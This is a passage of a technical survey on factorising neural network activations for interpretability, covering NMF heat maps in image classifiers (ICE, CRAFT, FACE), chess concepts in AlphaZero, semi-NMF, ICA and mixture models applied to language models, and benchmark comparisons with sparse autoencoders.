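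Finding the best factorisation is NP-hard in general, so researchers settle for a good local minimum. They may run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the best result, or compute a starting point from the singular value decomposition, which makes the result more repeatable. Many programs now alternate between two easier problems, solving for the best non-negative U with V fixed and then for the best non-negative V with U fixed, which also ends in a local minimum.

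### The choice of rank

The made-up layer also shows what happens at the wrong rank. With k = 1, the best factor is a multiple of (1, 1, 1), a blend of f1 and f2. With k = 3, the error is zero whether the third factor is a second copy of f1 or a separate factor for inputs with both features. Raising the rank can also change the factors already found, as when the blend at k = 1 disappears at k = 2. In PCA, by contrast, adding components leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

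The smallest k that reproduces a table exactly is its non-negative rank, which is 2 here. A 2019 thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, proposes this number as a measure of memorisation. A network that generalises can discard the differences between similar images, so their activations need fewer factors than in a network that has memorised its training images and has to keep them apart. Real activations rarely have a small exact rank, so in practice the user chooses k by judgement or by testing it on a task.

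### Heat maps of objects and parts

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* factorised the activations of one image at a time. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) stacked the flattened activations of a set of images and factorised them together, so that the same factor could appear in several images. The activations came from the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

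Collins and colleagues put each factor's coefficients back on the image grid and enlarged them to the size of the photograph, producing heat maps that mark the same thing in each picture. In photographs of a gymnast, a single factor (k = 1) covered most of the body. With two factors, the waist separated from the limbs. With three, the arms separated from the legs, and with four, a new factor marked the balance beam. The method also found sensible parts in photographs of pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which is an ImageNet class, and it worked with as few as five images.

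Collins and colleagues compared the heat maps with outlines drawn by people. They scored the match as the area the two regions share, as a percentage of the area they cover together. For whole objects, they used k = 1 and a processing step that fits the coarse heat map to the image.

| Image set | One NMF factor | Best of up to three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 76 | 75 |
| Pyramids | 70 | 57 |
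| Statue of Liberty | 62 | 94 |
| Gymnast | 52 | 94 |
| Taj Mahal | 51 | 91 |

The results were better on a larger test, in which methods had to draw a box around the common object in each of 20 sets of images. NMF placed the box correctly in 43.5% of cases, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method, though its score ranged from 8% for chairs to 75% for cats. On cow heads it scored 45, against 42 for a method trained on labelled body parts, but on horse heads it scored 31 against 47. Dedicated segmentation models have since far exceeded all these scores, but the scores remain useful as evidence that the factors roughly follow real objects and parts.

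Some low scores are due more to the human-drawn outlines than to the factors. With k = 3, two of the motorbike factors split the wheel into top and bottom, which the outlines didn't do. With k = 4, one factor marked people, who appear in 60% of the motorbike pictures. That factor describes the photographs well but is of little use for explaining what makes something a motorbike.

### From heat maps to explanations

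A heat map shows where a factor occurs, but not whether it affects the classifier's answer. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a method called ICE. ICE factorises the last convolutional layer's activations for images of one class and treats each factor as a "concept", the usual term in this literature.

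ICE relies on how classifiers such as ResNet50 end. The network averages its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the channels, with weights w and a constant b. Replacing the activations with their factors gives

class score ≈ Σⱼ (average coefficient of factor j) × (vⱼ · w) + b

so each factor has a fixed weight, vⱼ · w, which is the same for every image. If the made-up layer were the last one and a class had the weights (1, 1, 0), each unit of f1 would add 3 to the score and each unit of f2 would add 1. In earlier layers, the effect of a factor changes from image to image, and ICE has to use an average.

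The formula leaves out whatever the factors fail to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this loss by running the rest of the classifier on the reconstructed activations. With 30 or more factors, accuracy fell by 2% to 5%. An earlier method, ACE, couldn't make this check properly because it sorted pieces of images into clusters and discarded the pieces that didn't fit.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, built their table from random crops of images. They chose images by the class the network predicted, whether or not it was correct, because they wanted to explain the network rather than the labels. They enlarged each crop to full size and averaged its activations over all positions to get one row per crop. ACE had cut out irregular segments and filled the surroundings with a plain colour, which could distort the activations. Crops are less likely to do this,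 because many classifiers are trained on them.

CRAFT can also split a concept that is hard to understand. Late layers tend to merge features that indicate the same class, so one factor may cover several things that were separate earlier in the network. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that factor and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer to find sub-concepts.

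Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether this helped by asking 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people to find the odd one out among five crops, a task with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Experts were right 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.18). The other participants' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). In a second test, participants judged whether a crop fitted better with its concept or its sub-concept, and both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any narrower group that includes the crop will resemble it more closely.

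CRAFT estimates importance with Sobol indices, a tool for finding which inputs to a calculation matter most. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. If Mⱼ is the random number for factor j and Y is the resulting class score, then

Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mⱼ)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of Y's variance that would remain, on average, if only factor j varied. If Y were 3M₁ + M₂, the two indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. The index also includes effects that a factor has only in combination with others. In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index lowered the class score faster than removing them in the order given by an earlier, gradient-based measure.

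ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map only marked the region that mattered, while CRAFT identified the concepts behind the classification. The two most influential were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear while clearing snow.

### Keeping the classifier's predictions

NMF weighs reconstruction errors only by their size, but their effect on the classifier's prediction also depends on their direction. A small error can change the prediction if the class weights amplify its direction, while a larger error in another direction may have no effect. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tested this on images that ResNet-34 had labelled correctly. When they rebuilt the activations of train images from CRAFT's factors, ResNet-34 recognised only 40% of them as trains. The test was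 lenient because all of the images belonged to one class, so a reconstruction that always produced "train" would have scored 100%.

FACE therefore adds a second term to the NMF objective:

minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q), with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

Here p holds the class probabilities for the real activations and q those for the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more, and λ sets its weight. The multiplicative update rules no longer apply, so FACE takes gradient steps and resets any negative entry to zero.

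Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods with 25 factors each. Their deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls as they remove the most important concepts, and higher is better. These are the results for ResNet-34 on three image collections:

| Images | KL: ICE | KL: CRAFT | KL: FACE | Deletion: ICE | Deletion: CRAFT | Deletion: FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
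| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

FACE reduced KL divergence by more on a second classifier, MobileNetV2, where it was 0.22 on ImageNet, compared with 0.40 for CRAFT. A lower divergence is expected because FACE minimises it directly, so the deletion scores, which FACE doesn't optimise, are more informative.

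The guarantee is also fairly loose. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between p and q add up to at most √(2·KL). A divergence of 0.22 allows a total of 0.66, so the probability of a single class could still be off by 0.33 on average. FACE also needs tuning, since the best λ was about 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO, where very large values made the explanations worse, but 10⁵ for CelebA.

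Factors that follow the classifier more closely may be harder for people to recognise. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's leading concept was the hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face, which may well be right, but they did not run a user study.

### Chess ideas in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, which may be why their factors resemble human categories. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human chess ideas in its activations, mostly by testing for ideas defined in advance. It also used NMF to look for ideas that those tests might miss.

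After each of its 20 main blocks, the network has 256 activations for each square of the 8 × 8 board, all non-negative because of a ReLU. For each block, McGrath and colleagues flattened the activations for 10,000 random positions into a table of 640,000 rows, one per square of each position, and factorised it into 36 factors, giving 720 in all. To interpret a factor, they overlaid its coefficients on the chessboard for 50 random positions.

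Several factors in the early blocks matched familiar chess concepts. One showed where the player's pieces could move diagonally, and another showed the same for the opponent. In the first block, these covered only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. Each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a long move. A factor in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging an exchange of pieces. Another factor seemed to mark good moves for the player and had a high value on an undefended enemy queen.

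Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, or that a factor may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier blocks. Interpreting the heat maps also requires assuming that the activations at a square describe that part of the board. The network's design encourages this but doesn't enforce it, so information about one square could be stored at another.

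The researchers selected the readable factors as examples, and the interpretations held in most of the 50 positions. McGrath and colleagues say an interpretation needs a quantitative test before anyone treats it as definitive, ideally one that changes the position and checks that the factor responds as expected. The study shows that NMF can find human-like ideas in a network that never learned from people, but it doesn't show how much of the network those ideas describe.

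### How much depends on the researcher's choices

In all of these studies, researchers chose the rank, as well as the images and words for each factor. With so much freedom, almost any method might seem to give meaningful factors. User studies can test this by showing participants factors from different methods under the same conditions.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a study with 157 people. Each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five, each illustrated by example images. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

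| Classifier | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

All three methods used the same classes, the same rank of 10 and the same kind of display, so these choices can't explain NMF's large lead over PCA. NMF's lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The test images came from the 10% that activated the target concept most strongly, so the results apply to clear examples of a concept.

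The evidence from participants' own descriptions is weaker. They described each concept in one or two words, and Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions were. For the two ImageNet classifiers, the methods did not differ significantly. For the birds, descriptions of NMF and k-means concepts were more similar than descriptions of PCA ones. Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy. In the first row of the table, the PCA group was as confident as the NMF group, at about 78%, but was right half as often.

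The way concepts are presented also affects how easy an explanation is to understand. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) uses ICE's method to find concepts but replaces its weighted sum with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Participants found the resulting explanations easier to understand.

No single rank, or number of factors, is correct. Collins and colleagues matched human outlines of parts best with 3 to 5 factors. In the FACE experiments, the insertion and deletion scores rose steeply up to about 25 factors and then levelled off. A few factors may be enough to divide an animal into parts that people would name, but reproducing a classifier's behaviour takes more.

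A tougher test is whether the concepts help people predict what a network will do. Fel, Picard and colleagues showed participants images with the network's predictions and explanations, then asked them to predict its answers on new images. They divided each group's accuracy by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heat maps | ACE | Best ordinary heat map |
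|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Two species of fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The husky task used a biased classifier, and the concepts helped people discover what it was relying on. By the last session, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 95.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. None of the methods helped in the fox task, which involved complicated mistakes, and people who had seen CRAFT's concepts did worse than those who had seen no explanation.

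## Factorising language model activations, which take both signs

NMF suits the ReLU layers of image classifiers, but transformer activations can be negative. Residual stream entries can have either sign. Inside the MLPs, GPT-2 uses a smooth variant of ReLU that can output slightly negative values, and newer models such as Llama 3.1 compute each activation as the product of two numbers, either of which can be negative.

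A small change to the made-up layer shows why this matters. Suppose that f2 now suppresses neuron 2 instead of exciting it, so that its write direction is (0, −1, 2):

| Input contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| f2 alone | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NMF can't produce the −1, and the obvious fixes change the table's structure. If we replace negative numbers with zero, the first two rows no longer add up to the third. If we add 1 to every number, the empty input gains a pattern, and the table needs three factors instead of two. Barez and colleagues also warn that preprocessing activations to suit NMF may distort their structure.

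### Semi-NMF

The simplest solution is to drop half of the constraint. Semi-NMF, which Chris Ding, Tao Li and Michael Jordan described in 2010, keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the factors take either sign:

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0

An input can contain more or less of a factor, but never a negative amount. In the changed layer, f1 and f2 can again serve as the factors and reproduce the table exactly.

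Zeyu Yun and colleagues used a similar factorisation in 2021 on the hidden layers of BERT, an early transformer, mainly to study linguistic patterns. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to MLP neurons instead, so each factor is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. They also tested whether the factors affect the model's output.

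Their algorithm starts from random numbers and alternates between two updates. With U fixed, finding the best V is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

V ← AᵀU (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹

The small number λ keeps the inverse stable when two factors have nearly the same coefficients. With V fixed, the coefficients change by

U ← U × √( ([AV]₊ + U[VᵀV]₋) / ([AV]₋ + U[VᵀV]₊) )

where [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, [X]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones, and all other entries become zero. The multiplication by the root, the division and the root itself are entry by entry. Separating the terms by sign makes every number in the fraction non-negative, so no coefficient can fall below zero. As in NMF, the fraction equals 1 when AV = UVᵀV, and the coefficients stop changing.

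Under the weaker constraint, one factor can cancel part of another, so the argument for why NMF tends to find parts no longer holds. In the changed layer, for example, the factors (2, 2, −2) and f2 fit the table just as well as f1 and f2 do.

Shafran and colleagues limit this freedom by keeping only the largest 1% of entries in each factor, by absolute value, and setting the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose MLPs have 14,336 neurons, this leaves about 143 neurons per factor. In the changed layer, a limit of two neurons per factor would rule out (2, 2, −2) and leave f1 and f2 as the only exact solution, up to their order and lengths. Real activations never fit exactly, so the limit doesn't guarantee a unique solution for them.

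### Detecting and steering concepts

The researchers built their table from only 200 sentences. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They factorised the activations in several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, using 100 to 400 factors.

The first test measured concept detection. GPT-4o-mini described each factor from the inputs with the highest coefficients, then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the factor and any token's activations. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the average for the fitting sentences and the average for the neutral ones. A score of 0 means no difference. If the logarithm is natural, 0.7 means the average similarity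 is about twice as high for the fitting sentences.

More than 75% of the factors had positive scores. In Llama, the average score ranged from 0.48 in the last layer to 2.99 in the first, or typical ratios of about 1.6 and 20. The factors did about as well as or better than features from large public SAEs. They also outperformed SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences.

The second test measured steering. The researchers used the MLP's output weights to convert each factor into a residual-stream direction, then added that direction at seven strengths and with both signs while the model continued the text "I think that". GPT-4o-mini gave the continuations two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well they expressed the concept and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength and sign, and it is zero if either rating is zero.

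Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested, and it often matched or beat contrast vectors computed from neutral sentences and sentences about the concept. But the scores were still low. In Llama, they averaged 0.10 out of a possible 2 in the first layer and 0.45 in layer 23, the best of the five layers. In the later layers, the descriptions came from the tokens that each direction promotes, which makes the steering test easier for every method.

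Sparser factors gave higher steering scores. Keeping 1% of the entries scored higher than keeping 5% or 10% in all five layers tested. Sparsity made less difference to detection, where keeping 10% gave slightly higher scores in four of six layers.

Semi-NMF had an advantage over the public SAEs in these comparisons because its factors came from clean sentences written to illustrate a few concepts, whereas the public SAE features were a random sample from dictionaries trained on general text. The small SAEs had the same data as semi-NMF but were hard to train on so little of it. Many of their features were active almost everywhere or not at all, even after the researchers had trained 252 SAEs to find good settings. The results are good evidence that semi-NMF works better on small tables, but they don't show how it would compare on large ones.

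### From single weekdays to "day of the week"

Semi-NMF can also show how specific concepts combine into general ones. Shafran and colleagues first factorise the activations, then treat the factors themselves as the rows of a new table and factorise that with a smaller k:

A ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ and V₁ᵀ ≈ U₂V₂ᵀ, so A ≈ (U₁U₂)V₂ᵀ

The matrix U₂ gives the amount of each general factor in each specific factor. The product U₁U₂ has no negative entries, so the result is again a semi-NMF of the original activations, with fewer factors.

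They applied this repeatedly to GPT-2 Small's activations on sentences about units of time. Factors for individual weekdays merged into factors for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days in general. A separate factor for the weekend responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend". On more general text, factors for JavaScript and Python merged into one for programming. The reverse happens when researchers make an SAE larger, as one feature often splits into several.

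The weekday factors also share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified the neurons common to all seven days while the model continued "I think that". This raised the scores (logits) of all seven weekday tokens by between 4.7 and 6.0. They then amplified the neurons exclusive to each day. Thursday's neurons raised "Thursday" by 4.5, while Tuesday's raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered every other day by at least 2.2. Of the 42 effects on other days, 40 were negative. In the other two, Thursday's neurons slightly raised "Wednesday" and Saturday's slightly raised "Sunday". This supports the idea that a shared group of neurons represents weekdays and smaller groups select the day. It also suggests that the splitting of SAE features may reflect how the model combines neurons, and not just be a side effect of SAE training.

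### Independent component analysis

ICA instead assumes that the features occur independently of one another. Engineers use it to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. It builds on PCA in two steps.

The first step, whitening, divides each PCA coefficient by its standard deviation, so that every component has a variance of 1. In the changed layer, PCA returns (1, 1, −1)/√3 and (1, 0, 1)/√2, which are again the difference and sum of f1 and f2 instead of the features themselves. The second step rotates the whitened coefficients. Here the right rotation is 45 degrees:

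| Input contains | Whitened PCA coefficients | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | 1.41, 0 | 1, −1 |
| f2 alone | −1.41, 0 | −1, 1 |
| both | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 |
| neither | 0, −1.41 | −1, −1 |

After rotation, the first number is 1 when the input contains f1 and −1 otherwise, and the second number follows the same rule for f2. Each number changes by 2 when its feature appears, so the write directions are half of f1 and half of f2, which are (1, ½, 0) and (0, −½, 1). Unlike PCA, ICA can return write directions that aren't at right angles.

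ICA finds the rotation without knowing the features by making the distributions of the coefficients as far from a bell curve as possible. A mixture of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a coefficient whose distribution is far from that shape is more likely to measure a single feature. A common measure of this distance is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the whitened values, minus 3, which is 0 for a bell curve. In this table, it is −1 for both coefficients before the rotation and −2 after it, the furthest from 0 that any rotation can reach.

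Features in real text are usually rare, which makes their kurtosis large and positive. A feature present in 1% of tokens, always in the same amount, has an excess kurtosis of about 95. PCA would rank such a feature low, but whitening removes this disadvantage.

Whitening makes all of ICA's coefficients uncorrelated, so ICA can't exactly recover features that tend to occur together. It also returns at most one component per dimension of the activation space.

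### Making ICA work on language models

Barez and colleagues note that early studies found ICA no more interpretable than SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that this was partly due to the software. The usual algorithm, FastICA, improves the rotation step by step and stops once every component has stopped changing. In a language model, tokens with unusually large activations slow this down, and a few components may never stabilise, so a rule that requires all of them to do so rejects the whole layer.

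Liu and Han made three changes. They divided each row by its length before centring and whitening. If the strict rule failed, they still accepted a layer when 95% of its components had settled, and flagged the rest as unstable. If that also failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. With one million tokens from GPT-2 Small, the first two changes had these effects on how many of its 12 layers the algorithm accepted:

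| Activations | Strict rule | Strict rule or 95% settled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Rows divided by length | 8 | 10 |

Dividing by length did not always help. With 100,000 tokens, the algorithm accepted 7 layers under the strict rule with or without this division.

To find out whether the components mean anything, expert annotators examined 150 settled components, chosen at random from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They gave 127 high-confidence labels and found 8 components unclear. They also tested labels on pairs of sentences. For example, one component scored 22.4 in absolute value on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but 1.0 on "when" in the same position. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels on new sentences, supporting 121 and partly supporting the other six.

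The audit shows that people can usually describe an ICA component. The annotators didn't label PCA, SAE or random directions in the same way, so the audit doesn't show that ICA components are easier to describe than others. The second expert had also seen the first label. Many of the components were simple, with 98 of the 150 tied mainly to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as capital letters.

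ICA's objective may favour such patterns. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text it took to activate a component. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Components that depend on a longer passage are also harder to label from a few examples.

ICA and SAEs find some of the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the most similar write direction in a public SAE. The cosine similarity was 0.44 for the "after" component, 0.75 for one that responds to repetition and 0.10 for one about water. Among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match would have a similarity of about 0.15, so only the first two are real matches. ICA components also tend to stay active for longer than SAE features. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one financial component was active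 at "bank" and again around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most of the SAE features peaked at a single word or a short span.

### Regions with their own axes

PCA, semi-NMF and ICA all use one set of factors for every input. This can fail if different kinds of input vary in different ways. Suppose a layer gives (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) for two uses of one word, and (1, −1, 4) and (−1, 1, 4) for two uses of another. Neurons 1 and 2 rise and fall together for the first word and in opposite directions for the second. Over all four inputs, these patterns cancel out, so the covariance of neurons 1 and 2 is zero. The first principal component is neuron 3, which separates the words, but the variance is the same in every direction in the plane of the other two neurons, so PCA cannot single out either pattern.

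Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions and give each its own axes. An activation a in region r is approximately

a ≈ μᵣ + Bᵣz

where μᵣ is the centre of the region, the columns of Bᵣ are its axes, and z holds the activation's position along them. In the example, the centres are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4), and each region needs one axis, (1, 1, 0) for the first and (1, −1, 0) for the second. K-means also divides activations into groups, but it has only the centres.

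Statisticians call this model a mixture of factor analysers. It treats each region as an elongated bell-shaped cloud, and training adjusts the centres, axes and noise levels to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The model assigns a new activation mostly to the region under which it is most probable, which depends on each cloud's shape as well as the distance to its centre. The researchers trained 12 such models on residual-stream activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with 100 million tokens. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten axes per region.

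Some regions covered a broad theme and others a single word. The centre of one broad region promoted film and fiction genres, and its axes separated fantasy, television series and spy stories. In a narrow region centred on the word "National", one axis promoted "League" and "Football", and another promoted "Committee" and "Congress". Broad concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions from the models with 8,000 regions, a language model classified 61% as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

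On text from Wikipedia, the mixture reconstructed activations about as well as public SAEs. The figures are mean squared errors, comparable only within a row:

| Layer | SAE | Mixture, 32,000 regions | k-means, 32,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

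To steer the models, the researchers moved the activation part of the way towards a region's centre instead of adding a direction. The median score was roughly double that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except in Llama's layer 8. Adding the centre as a direction halved the average score in Gemma, from 0.24 to 0.12, which suggests that a centre works as a location rather than a direction. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any unsupervised method.

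Shafran, Ronen and colleagues also estimated how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting its parts by their length, and got 96% for the mixture and 29% for SAEs. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different procedures. For the mixture, annotators judged whether an activation's neighbours within its region had something in common. For SAEs, a language model judged whether each feature's published description fitted the context, so a poor description counted against the feature.

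### Benchmarks for detection and steering

No benchmark compares all these methods, and the existing benchmarks measure different things. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, starts from a fixed list of concepts. Its detection score measures how well a direction separates text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. Its steering score measures whether adding the direction makes a model write about the concept while still following instructions and writing fluently. According to Barez and colleagues, PCA did worse on both scores than most other methods, including SAEs. SAEs in turn did worse than simple methods that learn from labelled examples.

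SAEBench includes a sparse probing test. It picks the few features that differ most between two classes of text, such as world news and other news, and trains a simple classifier on those features alone. High accuracy means that a few features hold most of the relevant information. Liu and Han found that ICA came close to public SAEs in three models and consistently beat PCA. ICA and PCA contain nearly the same information when both keep all their components, so ICA's lead means that it concentrates this information in fewer components. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat smaller SAEs, so having a compact set of directions doesn't fully explain its results there.

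Another SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features most associated with one class and measures how classifiers for all classes change. A high score means the removal affects the target class and little else. ICA did better than public SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of features, but the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it when the test removed more. Removing the same number of features takes out a much larger share of ICA's components than of an SAE's features. Liu and Han advise against relying on this score alone because it can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

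### Localisation and the limits of one global factorisation

PCA does better on localisation, which tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. In MIB, a benchmark from 2025, researchers select components using labelled examples, change the activation along only those components and check whether the model's answers change as expected. In three tasks, the variable is a place's continent, country or language. In the fourth, it is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

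Shafran, Ronen and colleagues compared their mixture with published results for other methods. "Raw coordinates" means selecting individual coordinates of the residual stream, and DAS (distributed alignment search) is a supervised method that learns the directions themselves from labels. The figures are percentages:

| Task | Raw coordinates | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
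| Gemma: continent | 69.7 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 58.0 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 65.0 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: multiple choice | 82.1 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 78.1 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 63.1 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 60.4 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama: multiple choice | 75.0 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

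PCA and SAEs each beat the other in four of the eight comparisons. PCA's clearest lead is on multiple choice, where it is ahead by 13 points in Gemma and nearly 9 in Llama. Raw coordinates beat PCA in seven of the eight comparisons and SAEs in six, so neither method reliably improves on them. The mixture beats SAEs throughout, but the researchers trained it on the benchmark's own training examples and compared it with public SAEs trained on general text.

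Using only the mixture's centres in Gemma, without its axes, hardly changed the scores for continent, language and country, but reduced multiple-choice accuracy from 80% to 39%. The region an activation falls in is therefore enough to identify these facts about a place, but the position of the correct answer depends on differences within a region, which the axes describe.

The researchers also tested a single factor model for the whole space, with as many axes as one region of the mixture. It matched the mixture on the three tasks about places but reached only about 35% on multiple choice in both models. PCA is also a global factorisation and scored above 74% on the same task, so this result doesn't rule out global factorisations. The single factor model probably has too few axes to capture everything that varies across the space, while a mixture can use different axes in different regions.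 Some global directions are useful, as the Assistant Axis shows, but a factorisation with a few of them can miss variation that matters only for certain inputs.

### The case for large dictionaries

The main argument for SAEs is that they can have many more features than the activations have dimensions. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so ICA can return at most 768 components. If the superposition hypothesis is right, many features can't have their own component. In the steering comparison with the mixture, the public SAEs had 65,000 features for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama. Semi-NMF can in principle have more factors than dimensions, but Shafran, Geiger and Geva tested no more than 400 and leave open whether the method works with thousands.

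Large dictionaries also cover more text. Researchers who factorise 200 sentences have to start again for a new topic, whereas an SAE trained on billions of tokens can contain features that nobody thought to look for, including rare ones.

Training SAEs takes a lot of data, storage and computing power, however. According to Liu and Han, each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the collection as a whole required about 20 pebibytes of stored activations and more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han fitted ICA with one million tokens per layer. Other researchers can use public SAEs instead of training their own, but these don't exist for every model or layer.

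Small factorisations are therefore most competitive on narrow tasks, such as finding a few broad concepts, steering with them or classifying text from a handful of features. They are weaker when researchers need a detailed inventory of what a layer represents. Liu and Han suggest using ICA as a quick first look to decide which layers merit an SAE.

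## When the factors are unique and when they are arbitrary

A factorisation can fit the activations perfectly and still return the wrong factors, because other factors may fit just as well. If U and V reproduce the activation matrix and M is any k × k matrix that has an inverse, then

UVᵀ = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ)

so the new coefficients UM and the new factors in M⁻¹Vᵀ have the same product. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, use this identity to show that a factorisation without constraints is never unique. Some choices of M are harmless because they only reorder the factors or change their lengths or signs. All others mix the factors together. The factors are identifiable if the data and the constraints rule out every M that mixes them.

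In the made-up layer, where f1 = (2, 1, 0) and f2 = (0, 1, 2), one such M subtracts half of each factor from the other. The new factors are f1 − ½f2 = (2, 0.5, −1) and f2 − ½f1 = (−1, 0.5, 2).

| Input contains | Coefficients on f1 and f2 | Coefficients on the mixed factors |
|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | 1, 0 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| f2 alone | 0, 1 | 0.67, 1.33 |
| both | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

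Both pairs of factors reproduce all twelve activations exactly, but they describe the inputs differently. With the mixed factors, every input except the empty one contains some of both. PCA excludes the mixed pair because its factors aren't at right angles, and NMF excludes it because they have negative entries. K-means allows each input only one factor, so it excludes the pair too.

K-means can still have several best answers. With k = 2, grouping "both" with "f1 alone" and "neither" with "f2 alone" gives the centres (2, 1.5, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1). Swapping the roles of f1 and f2 gives (1, 1.5, 2) and (1, 0.5, 0). Both groupings have a squared error of 5, and no other grouping has a lower error.

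### PCA and tied variances

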